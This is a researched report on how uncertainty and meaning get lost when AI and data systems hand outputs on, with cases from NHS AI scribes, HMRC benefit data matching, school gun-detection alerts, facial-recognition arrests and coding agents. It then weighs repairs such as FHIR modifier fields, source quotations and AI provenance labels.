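Evidence from actual patients is thinner. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people volunteered. Several had found errors that a health professional had missed. One, who also worked in healthcare, spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. Another person found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England reasonably considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

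More examples appeared at the end of August. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which follows a report in *The Guardian*, describes a test result of "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. A scribe left out "null", and the patient was told of damage that the test had not found. In this case the scribe was first a downstream system that misread a correct result, and it then passed the error on to whoever used its output.

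Other scribes swapped a drug for one with a similar name and left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription. In one of the article's examples, a scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. This contradicts the article's conclusion that nobody was misled by a hallucinated fact, only by real sentences recorded slightly wrong.

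Information can also be lost when a patient and a doctor see different texts. In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a patient describes filling in online forms that an AI system then summarised. Several times, the doctor had clearly not seen the information. The patient could not tell whether the summary had left it out or the doctor had not read it.

Doctors who use AI scribes report both benefits and errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, 141 of whom used a scribe. Of those 141, 32% encountered errors often or always, but 55% rated the notes better than their standard ones. Records also contained many mistakes before scribes were introduced. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports a survey that covered errors from any source, including wrong personal details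 and missing diagnoses.

An AI scribe can pass an official selection process and still be unreliable. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of the 20 systems that the Canadian province had approved for its doctors. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that nine of them invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed. The tests used only two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), so they can reveal a fault but not how often it occurs.

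### From words to codes

An AI system can also turn a note directly into coded data. In the design by Brens and colleagues, a search tool first finds candidate codes for the terms in a note. A language model then writes a FHIR record under a schema, and HL7's official validator checks it and returns any errors, up to three times.

The paper includes counts of missed and wrong entries, but its captions describe the main results as placeholders for experiments still to be run. None of its numbers should therefore count as measurements. Its examples are still useful as illustrations of what can go wrong when a program extracts codes:

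| The note | The coded record | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Held home AAS due to GI bleed" | No entry for aspirin | The system missed the abbreviation AAS |
| "Type 2 diabetes mellitus with neuropathy" | Diabetes, with no type | The code was too general |
| "Metformin held; Lisinopril 10mg daily continued" | A 10 mg dose of metformin | The dose went to the wrong drug |
| One raised blood pressure reading | High blood pressure as a diagnosis | A single measurement became a disease |

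A validator that checks fields and codes could accept all four records. Metformin exists, 10 mg is a dose, and nothing in the structure links the dose to the drug the doctor meant.

Brens and colleagues also tell the model not to create a Condition for anything negated, ruled out or hypothetical. This is a sensible precaution against recording "no pneumonia" as pneumonia, but it means a later program can't distinguish a disease that a doctor ruled out from one that nobody considered. A model might also treat "possible pneumonia" as hypothetical and leave it out, although the schema has a required field that could mark it as provisional.

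Singh (2026), in *NSIDDx*, kept denied symptoms in the data and found that they could change sides. The system suggests diagnoses from a case description and is meant for clinics without specialists or a reliable internet connection. It gives each symptom a value of +1 if the patient has it, −1 if the patient denies it and 0 if the record doesn't mention it. It then compares these values with each disease's usual symptoms:

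```
score = sum of (patient value × disease value) / number of symptoms in the disease profile
```

Suppose a disease has ten expected symptoms, each with the value +1, and a patient has four of them and denies a fifth. The score is (4 − 1) / 10, or 0.3. It rises to 0.4 if the system loses the denial and to 0.5 if the system records the denied symptom as present, so reversing a denial causes twice the error of losing it.

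In tests on 750 published case reports, Singh found 26 cases in which the system had matched a denied symptom to a positive medical term. "Denied: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) became hemoptysis. "Denied: pain" became insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, and "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance. Singh doesn't report how many denials the system processed, so the 26 cases don't give an error rate.

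The error seems to come from the matching step. When the system can't find the exact words in its dictionary, a separate model looks for the term with the most similar meaning. "No hemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" concern the same symptom, so this model can rate them as very similar even though one denies the symptom. A better language model at the start of the process would not necessarily fix this, because the language model's output was correct and still included the denial when the matching began.

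The language model itself made the opposite error. In a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it listed seven symptoms as absent, but the report had explicitly denied only one of them. The six invented denials lowered the score for the correct diagnosis to −0.024. When a researcher removed them, the score rose to 0.073, and when the researcher also added an enlarged spleen, which the system had missed, sarcoidosis moved to first place. Singh used a small, compressed model that runs on an ordinary computer, and a current commercial model might invent fewer denials.

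### What the VA failures can teach about AI

An interaction check that receives the wrong drug code will give the wrong answer whether the code came from a programming error or a language model, so the VA's experience with stored data applies directly to AI. If a hospital replaces a faulty AI scribe with a better one, new notes improve, but last year's invented allergies stay in the record until someone finds and removes them. Testing only what a model writes is also not enough, because Singh's denials and the VA's drug identifiers both went wrong after leaving the first system.

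Affected records are harder to find when the errors come from AI. The VA's lost orders were all in one queue, and its wrong identifiers came from one fault in a known piece of software, so engineers could in principle work out which entries the fault had affected. A diagnosis invented by AI looks like any other, so to find it someone has to check the record against a recording of the consultation, a reliable letter or the patient's memory.

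Some AI errors are more regular than that. All 53 findings that Fox and colleagues grouped as dropped diagnoses came from one scribe and occurred in both of its note formats. A vendor that learned of such a pattern could probably correct it and search for the older notes it had affected.

The VA's old software could also reject an invalid order because a definite rule set out which locations were valid, but no similar rule separates a true "likely angina" from a false one. A program can require a source for the diagnosis, or a person's approval, but in London the wrong version was saved even after a person had noticed the error.

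The VA's figures also can't be used to estimate how often AI output causes harm. The VA's reviewers started with a list of lost orders and looked up what had happened to the patients. No such list exists for AI scribes in ordinary use, and the closest substitute is the set of errors that patients happen to notice and report.

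## What has gone wrong in deployed systems outside medicine?

*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by Britain's public auditor, the National Audit Office, gives one of the fullest accounts of a misreading outside medicine. It explains how the country's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit in 2025 for thousands of families who were entitled to it.

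### A booked flight taken for emigration

Parents can claim child benefit only while they live in the UK, but some keep claiming after they move abroad. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compare airline data with the list of claimants. The Home Office then passed on the names of people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

The airline data record what passengers intended to do, so someone who books a flight and never boards looks the same as someone who left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and people who booked business trips and then changed their plans. The match also showed a departure and no return for some families who flew out of Northern Ireland, came back through Ireland and crossed the land border.

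In the 2025 rollout, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and wrote to the parents asking for proof that they lived in the UK. For the Northern Irish families, this was strictly a misreading, because they had no return flight to the UK to record and HMRC took the missing record as a sign that they were still abroad. Other cases also involved an error earlier in the process. Simon Pilbrow flew from Heathrow to Vienna for a five-day holiday in 2023 and flew back to Heathrow, but HMRC later wrote that it had no record of his return, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

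HMRC had known from the start that travel data could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll tax system for signs that the person still worked in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the rollout, HMRC couldn't get the experienced staff it had planned on, so it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process.

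| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll check before suspending payments | Yes | No |
| Travel records searched | Last 12 months | Last five years |
| Confirmed as ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible, or removed after a payroll check | 46% | 59% |

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the rollout. It attributes the lower share of ineligible claimants to its later decision to let people confirm eligibility by phone without documents. If that is right, some of the 59% may not have been entitled to the money.

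The match was useful for finding people to ask. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, and 61% of enquiries in the pilot found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. But about four in ten pilot enquiries found no ineligible claimant, even with the payroll check in place. That is a weak basis for stopping a family's child benefit before asking them anything, especially when the questions come in a 14-page letter, as they did for trips to most of Europe.

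Dropping the check was a management decision, and HMRC accepts that its oversight was weak. Nobody had overall responsibility for the scheme, and staff changed the process without formally assessing the risks. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, added sea and rail crossings to the data, and gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments.

### The alert stayed on the screen

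Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School who was sitting outside with friends after football practice. Allen said that several officers arrived, pointed their guns, handcuffed him and found a bag of Doritos (Griffin, 2025).

School safety staff had already cancelled the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

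| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the police department review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

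The false alarm was an upstream error, though people disagree about its cause. The company attributed the error to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The inspector general also found no bias in the software, a finding that Allen's grandfather disputes.

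The school system expects false alarms. Omnilert has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. An alert therefore means a trained reviewer should look at an image. Principals get the same notifications, but only for awareness, and are supposed to contact the central safety office if they have concerns. Kenwood's principal took the alert as an unresolved threat.

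The alert came as a text with a link to a video, which the principal opened and paused to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as a separate text and did not change the alert the principal was looking at. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand could overlook it. The principal described watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, and noticing the cancellation only after officers had cleared the grounds.

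The remaining context was then lost over two phone calls. The report of a suspicious person with a weapon didn't mention that the alert came from a camera or that reviewers had rejected it. Officers still came with guns drawn, even though one of those reviewers worked with the police department and ten of the fifteen people who received the notification belonged to it.

School officials said at the time that Omnilert had worked as intended, and GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended its use. Their position is reasonable if Omnilert's job is to flag images and leave the judgment to reviewers. But the school system also chose to send the alerts to principals, and that part failed. The school system told investigators that administrators had received training before Omnilert went live, but it had no attendance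 logs to prove it. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use the Omnilert app instead of texts so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

### A lead that became an identification

Facial-recognition software compares a face with a collection of photos and returns those that look similar. Police guidance often warns against reading more into the result. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, cited by the civil-liberties group ACLU of Minnesota, calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more". Detroit's police policy describes a match as an investigative lead that officers must not treat as a positive identification.

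Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case. MPR News (2026) reports that they ran the photos on the fake IDs from their case through their own facial-recognition software, and that the search led to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. West Fargo's police chief described the result as a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026), and his department sent the information to Fargo.

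Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, explained the mistake at a press conference in March 2026. His detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos, and had mistaken the ID for the one used in Fargo's own case. They therefore treated a result about a picture on an ID card in one investigation as evidence about a woman on video in another. A Fargo detective then made a comparison with the surveillance images, and police in Tennessee arrested Lipps on a Fargo warrant. Lipps, who says she has never been to Fargo, spent more than five months in custody. Fargo's police first interviewed her in December, the month of her release.

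In WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, Zibolski himself said that West Fargo's system "made that identification of Ms. Lipps", then corrected himself, saying, "It’s not an identification, it’s a potential suspect".

It is unclear whether the software made an error. If someone else had used a fake ID with a real photo of Lipps, the match would have been correct but would still have led the police to an innocent woman. Fargo has not cleared her. The interim chief, Travis Stefonowicz, told A&E that the first investigation "could have been more complete" but that prosecutors might file charges again if new evidence supported them.

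The two police departments also disagree about what happened. According to The Slop News, a weak source, West Fargo's chief, Pete Nielsen, says his department did send photos to the state's intelligence centre, which reached the same conclusion as the department's software. KVRR quotes a statement, apparently from West Fargo, that its detectives "did not have enough evidence to charge any person of interest". If the statement is West Fargo's, the department that ran the search had less confidence in the match than Fargo did. Fargo has since stopped using West Fargo's results and now requires a commander's approval before detectives submit a photo for a search.

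Police elsewhere have made similar mistakes. A Washington Post investigation that included *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that officers treated facial recognition matches as evidence of guilt with little or no further work, according to the Online Journalism Awards' summary. Further work can also give false reassurance. ACLU of Georgia describes cases in which police put the person chosen by the software into a photo lineup with people who looked less like the suspect. Witnesses picked the closest likeness, and at least seven people were wrongly arrested. The match determined which face the witness would find most familiar, so the match and the witness's choice are not independent evidence, even though they seem to be in the case file.

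Police records can also omit where a lead came from. The Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations from police departments in 15 states. Its reporters found that officers often hid their use of facial recognition software, for instance by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", according to the text reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, a criminal-justice group, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who leave facial recognition out of a warrant application are "hiding or burying the unreliable step". A judge who doesn't know that a case depends on a match can't give the match less weight.

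These failures include human decisions that no software forced. A detective who reads "potential suspect" correctly can still seek a warrant too early.

### Success codes for commands that never ran

In the cases so far, an organisation misread a computer's output. Coding agents, AI models that write and run software, can also misread output. When an agent runs a command, it gets back any text the command printed and an exit code, which is 0 for success and another number for failure.

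*Agent cannot run any CLI commands*, a user's report from early 2026 on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a fault in this handoff. Every command returned exit code 0, no text and a running time of 0 milliseconds, even `false`, which always fails. The project folder had been renamed, but the agent was still trying to work in the old one, so nothing ran. Restarting the computer and reinstalling Cursor did not help. The user found the cause by accident, when the old folder name appeared in one of the agent's commands, and fixed the problem by telling the agent that the folder no longer existed.

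The reply on the forum agreed that the tool should have shown a clear error instead of "fake results". The fault was therefore upstream of the agent: 0 means success, and the tool sent 0 for commands that had not run. An agent that believed it would have been reading the code correctly. (The missing text was still a clue, since `echo hello` should at least print "hello".)

The damage was limited because every command failed and the user soon noticed. One false 0 in the middle of a long job could do more harm. For example, an agent that gets a 0 for a failed backup may go on to delete the original.

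In *Agent terminal*, another report on the same forum, the commands did run, but the agent received only the exit code and none of the text. An exit code of 0 may be correct here and still give the agent too little information. For example, `git status` lists the files that have changed in a project, and it succeeds whether there are none or fifty. An agent that takes the 0 and the empty text to mean "no changes" has misread the result.

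The best-known case of this kind is much less certain. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, had lost his files while moving them to a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent failed to create the folder, carried on as if it existed, and overwrote all but one of the files. The proposed explanation is that Windows treats a move to a missing folder as a rename, so each file would get the same new name and replace the one before it.

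In a Hacker News thread copied by frontpage, programmers doubted this explanation. One objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name. Another pointed out that the output showed no file with the name the explanation predicts. A third thought Windows would have created the missing folder, so the critics also disagreed with each other. Gupta had written the analysis with AI help and admitted knowing almost nothing about how the Windows commands work.

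The agent's description of its moves as ones "which I misinterpreted as successful" adds little, because a model writes such an explanation from the text of the session and has no separate record of why it acted. Gupta's files apparently disappeared after the agent continued past a failed step, but the evidence doesn't establish how, so the case isn't a confirmed example of a misread error code.

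### Why the cases can't be counted

Public incident databases make cases like these easier to find, but counting their entries doesn't show how many cases they contain, because one entry can cover many. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers many wrongful arrests across the United States, including that of Christopher Gatlin, who spent more than 16 months in jail. Another covers only Gupta's lost files and is based on a single news report.

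The collections also classify incidents loosely. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines Gupta's case with a different fault, a security flaw that let attackers run commands and steal data. OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) classifies the British scheme as AI because it "automatically tracks and flags individuals". Many ordinary database programs do that, and the National Audit Office describes the scheme as data matching. Both OECD summaries are labelled as AI-generated and carry a notice that they don't represent the organisation's official views. A count of AI incidents based on such entries will include some that involve no AI model.

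Even a well-documented incident can have several totals. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* says HMRC at first reported that it had confirmed 3,673 of the 23,794 claimants, or 15%, as eligible. HMRC had not finished checking the rest, so they were not necessarily ineligible. The article's headline already put the share of parents wrongly targeted at 63%. The Detail later reported about 13,700 wrongful suspensions, or 58%. When the National Audit Office announced its findings, it gave a figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants, which probably leaves out people whom HMRC removed after a payroll check.

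Complaints and compensation payments are an even worse guide to the number of cases. HMRC told the auditors that both had remained low. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, although there were more than 8,000 cases.

Whether anyone reports an error also depends on whether it stops a payment or lets one continue. Parents notice when a payment stops. But if the data contain a return flight that an emigrant booked and never took, HMRC may conclude that the person lives in the UK and keep paying, and the person has no reason to complain. HMRC's figures show how often matches flagged the wrong people, but they can't show how many people abroad were missed.

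Most cases come with even less information. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports that the Post found eight wrongful arrests and considered them "probably a small sample of the problem", since most police departments don't have to disclose their use of facial recognition. Calculating a rate of wrongful arrests would require the number of searches, how many led to an arrest, and how many of those arrests were wrong. For Baltimore County, the public record includes thousands of alerts and one cancelled alert that led to drawn guns. It doesn't show how often a principal missed a cancellation and only went outside to look for a student, since newspapers would have had nothing to report.

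None of these cases shows a hedge such as "possible" being lost when another program stores a language model's answer, although the experiments with medical summaries show how easily a hedge can be lost. The cases also don't show errors compounding along a chain of AI agents. They come from benefits, schools, policing and programming, so they provide no estimate for banks or customer service. When a hedge is dropped, the record is still valid and the program keeps running, so the loss may go unnoticed unless it has a visible consequence, like the screening letter that alerted the man in London to his false diabetes diagnosis.

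## Which repairs keep the meaning, and what do they cost?

Developers can preserve hedges by adding a field for uncertainty to the data and requiring the receiving software to read it, or they can compare an output with its source afterwards. Both take time and money, and this burden often falls on the people who run the receiving software, even though the problem began with the sender.

### Room for a true answer

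The support-ticket form that offered only "calm", "frustrated" and "angry" needs a fourth value for calls that nobody transcribed. Such escape values helped some models far more than others in the experiments with forms, so a developer has to test one with the model that will fill in the form.

A stated reason makes the escape value more useful, and a text field can hold anything the designer didn't foresee:

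```
{"missing_reason": "call_not_transcribed",
 "sentiment": "insufficient_evidence",
 "caveat": "Third contact about the same fault"}
```

A program that receives "call_not_transcribed" can order a transcript, but if it receives "customer_said_nothing", there is nothing to order. If the field is simply blank, the program can't distinguish between a call that wasn't transcribed, a customer who said nothing, and a model that skipped the field.

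FHIR allows this even in required fields. HL7's *Conformance Rules* lets a field that is present hold an extension, such as the reason the data is missing, instead of a value.

An ordinary program can't act on the free text in the caveat field, but it can send a person every record that has a caveat. This works only while caveats are rare, because staff will soon stop reading them if the model adds one to every record. No published test seems to measure whether caveat fields reduce errors in the receiving system.

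Most of the added work and risk is in that system. A database that accepted three moods must now accept a fourth value, and whoever writes the monthly report must decide how to count it. An older program may reject the new value, which stops the transaction. Or it may replace any value it doesn't recognise with a default such as "calm", so that the repair causes a new misreading.

Tests by Lin and by Lee and colleagues showed that models also tend to answer better if they reason before filling in the fields. This requires generating more text and, with a separate draft, adds another handoff. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee accurate fields, since one of Barali and Paudel's models padded its lists more often with its reasoning mode on. The draft is still worth storing because it may contain a hedge that the fields left out.

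### Rules that stop a record

A schema can require a dose to be a number, and a domain rule can then compare it with the normal range for that drug. Another rule might compare a dish's ingredients with a customer's allergies. In OrderBench, that rule would have stopped the order of satay noodles for the customer with a peanut allergy, provided the model had recorded the allergy.

FHIR has many rules for its records, and breaking one counts as an error or a warning. But HL7 doesn't require systems to check records against these rules or the schema.

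A rule protects nobody unless the program fails closed. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 records a day, 100 of them wrong. A rule stops 60 of the wrong ones, along with 2% of the 9,900 correct ones:

```
wrong records stopped      60
correct records stopped   198
share of stops justified  60 / 258 ≈ 23%
```

If each stopped record takes five minutes to check, the hospital needs 21.5 hours of staff time a day to prevent 60 errors. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for misspelled street names. Someone also has to know that the stopped records exist. At the VA, lost orders sat in a queue that nobody was watching.

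### The source beside the value

A program that extracts a diagnosis can keep the sentence it came from:

```
{"diagnosis": "pneumonia",
 "source": "Possible pneumonia; pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded."}
```

Quoting the source sentence from the note beside each diagnosis lets readers recover a hedge that the diagnosis field dropped. Code can also check that the quoted sentence occurs in the note, which catches invented quotations. The quotation doesn't help a program that only counts diagnoses, and it can't reveal a finding that the model left out, because that finding has no entry to attach a source to.

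Storing the passages takes space. At a meeting of FHIR developers reported in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), Sam Schifman of Red Hat argued that such references belong in a separate provenance record because many receivers would never use them. A receiver that needs them must then fetch a second record.

Showing the source may not save reviewers any time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases with the patient's chart beside the text. The paper describes their ratings of how efficiently they could find information as strong, but the average was 5.08 out of 10, where 5 apparently meant the same as their usual way of working. The physicians changed only about 8% of the text, but reviews took as long as before because they still had to check everything.

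### Comparing the meaning before and after

A team can test a handoff by sending through a text with a known doubt in it and looking for the doubt at the other end. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, did this with 300 hospital admissions:

1. A model reworded a passage in the patient's record.
2. It made a second version of the record, which differed only by one added diagnosis, described as possible and unresolved. Nothing else in the record mentioned that diagnosis.
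3. Another model summarised each version.
4. The model that had written the two versions compared the summaries and labelled the diagnosis in each as confirmed, possible or absent. The researchers call a confirmed diagnosis "hardened" and a possible one "carried".

The main model tested, Gemma 4 26B, repeated the planted diagnosis in 25% of cases when it was a common companion of the patient's main illness and in 16% when it was not, though the difference could be chance. The model nearly always kept the hedge, and at most 0.6% of the summaries gave the diagnosis as confirmed. This is much better than in Du and colleagues' summaries, where roughly 40% of findings became definite. The planted text stated explicitly that the question was open, which is probably harder to lose than a single "possible".

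Keeping the hedge was not enough to make the summaries safe. A clinician reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses and judged 14 unsupported by the record. Seven of those reached the summary, and five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The usual scores for summary quality showed no detectable change, so only the paired comparison revealed the problem. But that comparison covers only the doubts that somebody thought to plant.

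In ordinary use, developers have no second version to compare the output with, so they often have another model check it against the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on 500 pairs of medical notes, each a good note and a copy with one error. The judges scored the bad copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%.

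Rewording the prompt and letting several judges vote did not produce a usable detector. It helped more to have the model list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this as a single request and as a series of separate checks. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, 200 of which lack a fact. With the detection rates from the study, the results would be:

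| Method | Bad notes flagged | Bad notes missed | Good notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 74 | 126 | 50 |
| Separate checks | 49 | 151 | 22 |

The single request finds more missing facts and costs about a tenth as much for a single note, but it raises more than twice as many false alarms. If 20 of the 1,000 notes lacked a fact, it would flag about 7 of those and 61 good ones. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, for example when the conclusion cited an examination finding that was missing from the examination section. Fox and colleagues also had to reset the thresholds before the checks worked on notes from real products.

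Another option is to give a clinician a ranked list of likely omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) had two clinicians judge 250 candidates from 25 AI summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them meaningful omissions, but both did for only 71. Between 44% and 72% of the list therefore wasted the reader's time, depending on whether one clinician's judgment is enough or both must agree. A comparison system built on GPT-5 mini did worse, with corresponding counts of 83 and 17. The clinicians' disagreement also limits any automatic test, because there is no single right answer to test against.

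### Fields that a receiver may not ignore

A caveat helps only if the receiver reads it, and many programs ignore fields they don't recognize. FHIR therefore separates information that is safe to ignore from information that isn't. If a program ignores whose blood pressure a record describes, the rest of the data is incomplete but still true. If it ignores a status of "entered-in-error", it treats a measurement that never took place as real. HL7 calls a field that isn't safe to ignore a modifier, and a program that uses the data must take the modifier's effect into account. It can meet this requirement by rejecting every record whose status it doesn't support. Servers that pass on whole records unchanged don't have to check modifiers.

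Developers can add modifiers of their own. They put them under the name `modifierExtension`, so a receiver can tell that something important is there even if it has never encountered that particular extension. HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions* includes an example that language software might produce from the words "No evidence of pneumonia". Simplified, it looks like this:

```
{"resourceType": "Condition", "subject": "Patient/example",
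 "code": "Pneumonia",
 "modifierExtension": {"condition-negated": true}}
```

A program that reads only the first two lines records that the patient has pneumonia. The rules give a receiver four choices: apply the modifier correctly, reject the record, show people its readable text without extracting any data, or send it to a person. If the modifier applies to only one part of a record, such as one of two blood pressure readings, the receiver may drop that part and use the rest.

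The discharge note with two rival diagnoses would fit into FHIR's existing fields. Possible pneumonia on its own could be "provisional", but with an embolism as the alternative, "differential" is closer to what the physician meant:

| The physician's meaning | FHIR entry | What is left if a receiver ignores the code |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia is one explanation | Condition: pneumonia, with `verificationStatus` "differential" | The patient has pneumonia |
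| An embolism is another | Condition: pulmonary embolism, with `verificationStatus` "differential" | The patient has an embolism as well |
| Nobody has done the CT scan | Observation: clot on CT, with no value and `dataAbsentReason` "not-performed" | A scan with an empty result |

Some meaning is still missing. The same code covers both likely and remote explanations, and nothing links the missing scan to the embolism. `verificationStatus` is a modifier but `dataAbsentReason` is not, so a receiver may ignore the last row's code without breaking the rule. If the hospital then codes the stay for billing, the coding guidelines remove the hedge.

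Even HL7's own advice could let the hedge through. *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions* is for developers who copy FHIR records into OMOP, a common format for research databases. It has a table of status codes that change a record's meaning, and for `verificationStatus` the table gives only "refuted" and "entered-in-error". A developer who worked from that table alone would store both of the physician's possible diagnoses as real ones. (HL7 covers status fields in more detail elsewhere in the same guide.)

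Must-understand fields create work for receivers. HL7 recommends that each organisation keep a register of every modifier extension it may encounter, with instructions for handling each one, and update the register whenever it connects a new data source. A receiver will often have to stop when it encounters an unfamiliar modifier. A proposed clarification in HL7's *FHIR-40409*, which is still unresolved, says that outside a few special cases "rejection is usually the only safe action".

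This is why most fields can't have the same protection. In the developers' discussion *Where are we on my isMod tracker* (2018), Lloyd McKenzie argued that if receivers could not safely ignore ordinary extensions, they would have to build a custom interface for each sender. HL7 would also like modifiers to be required fields wherever possible, but a lot of older data lacks the information. Rejecting every diagnosis without a `verificationStatus` would exclude many correct records along with the doubtful ones.

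### A label that means only "AI was involved"

HL7 is also writing a standard, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, for marking health data that AI produced or changed. Its one mandatory label is the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which goes on every record that AI influenced, even if only one field came from a model. The code is always in the same place, so a program can find it without knowing the record's type.

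HL7 acknowledges that the label doesn't show how much of the record AI affected or whether a clinician reviewed the result. A doctor's own note with one AI-suggested code gets the same label as a diagnosis that AI invented and nobody read. Developers can also label individual fields, which shows where AI was involved but not whether anyone checked the result. An earlier draft had extra codes for some of this context, but HL7 removed them as experimental.

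A label may achieve little. The London man falsely diagnosed with diabetes still got the screening letter, even though the summary in his record was already marked as the work of an AI tool.

An optional provenance record can hold more detail, such as the model, its version, the prompt, the data it received and the person who verified the output. Because the record is optional, a receiver that finds none cannot conclude that AI played no part. Provenance can also get left behind when data move, because it is a separate record. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a co-author of the guide, gives two ways around this: putting the provenance inside the record it describes, or requesting it in the same search. Either makes the message larger.

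Provenance is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a hospital learns that one version of an AI scribe invented allergies, it can search for that version's output. The VA's experience with stored drug codes suggests it will need to. With only the AI label, the hospital couldn't separate that version's output from other AI output.

A program could also use the label to skip AI summaries and read the original notes instead. Liu and colleagues added AI-written summaries to patients' records until the summaries made up half the text. The next model's summaries then scored 0.43 to 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than when the added text was copied from human notes or was standard filler. But Liu and colleagues found no such harm when a model merely reworded human notes, so a filter based on the label would also discard useful text.

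HL7 had not officially published the guide by late November 2026. The version put to a vote in January carried a notice that HL7 had published no official version. The November draft is numbered as the first trial-use release but is still marked "not an authorized publication". The guide's requirements have changed a good deal. As recently as July, HL7 left labelling optional because labels might have adverse effects in some cases.

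One product already uses the guide. Health Samurai reports that Malte Sussdorff told the August meeting his software was running in two German medical practices with about ten doctors. It turns dictation into text, extracts FHIR records and saves them with provenance once a doctor approves. At the time, it recorded the optional provenance but not the label, which has since become mandatory. Sussdorff decided during the meeting to add the label. The original work took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation, so the sender's work can be small.

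Sussdorff's software will show an "AI assisted" mark beside each affected field, which a doctor can click for details. This should work well while such fields are rare. If AI drafts most of the record, the mark will be on nearly everything and won't help a doctor decide what to check.

The November draft also has a new extension for the certainty of an AI inference, according to HL7's list of changes. The extension gives confidence scores a standard place, but a score still has to be calibrated, and the sender has to specify which claim it applies to. Unless HL7 makes the extension a modifier, receivers may ignore it.

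### What MCP and A2A carry

Outside medicine, many AI agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) to exchange work with other agents. The MCP specification of June 2025 lets a tool publish a schema for its results. The tool must then return data that fit the schema, and the receiving software should check that they do. A separate flag indicates whether the call failed. In A2A version 0.3 (July 2025), a message can contain text, files or structured data, and a task has a state such as "completed", "failed" or "input-required".

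Neither specification has a standard field for uncertainty. A task can be "completed" whether the agent's confidence was high or it chose narrowly between two answers, and a successful tool call may return a guess. Developers can put a confidence score or a caveat in their own schema, or in the space both protocols reserve for extra information, but another company's agent may not be able to interpret it. A2A comes closest to a must-understand rule, because an agent can declare an extension that others must support to work with it. Both protocols change often, and later versions may add more.

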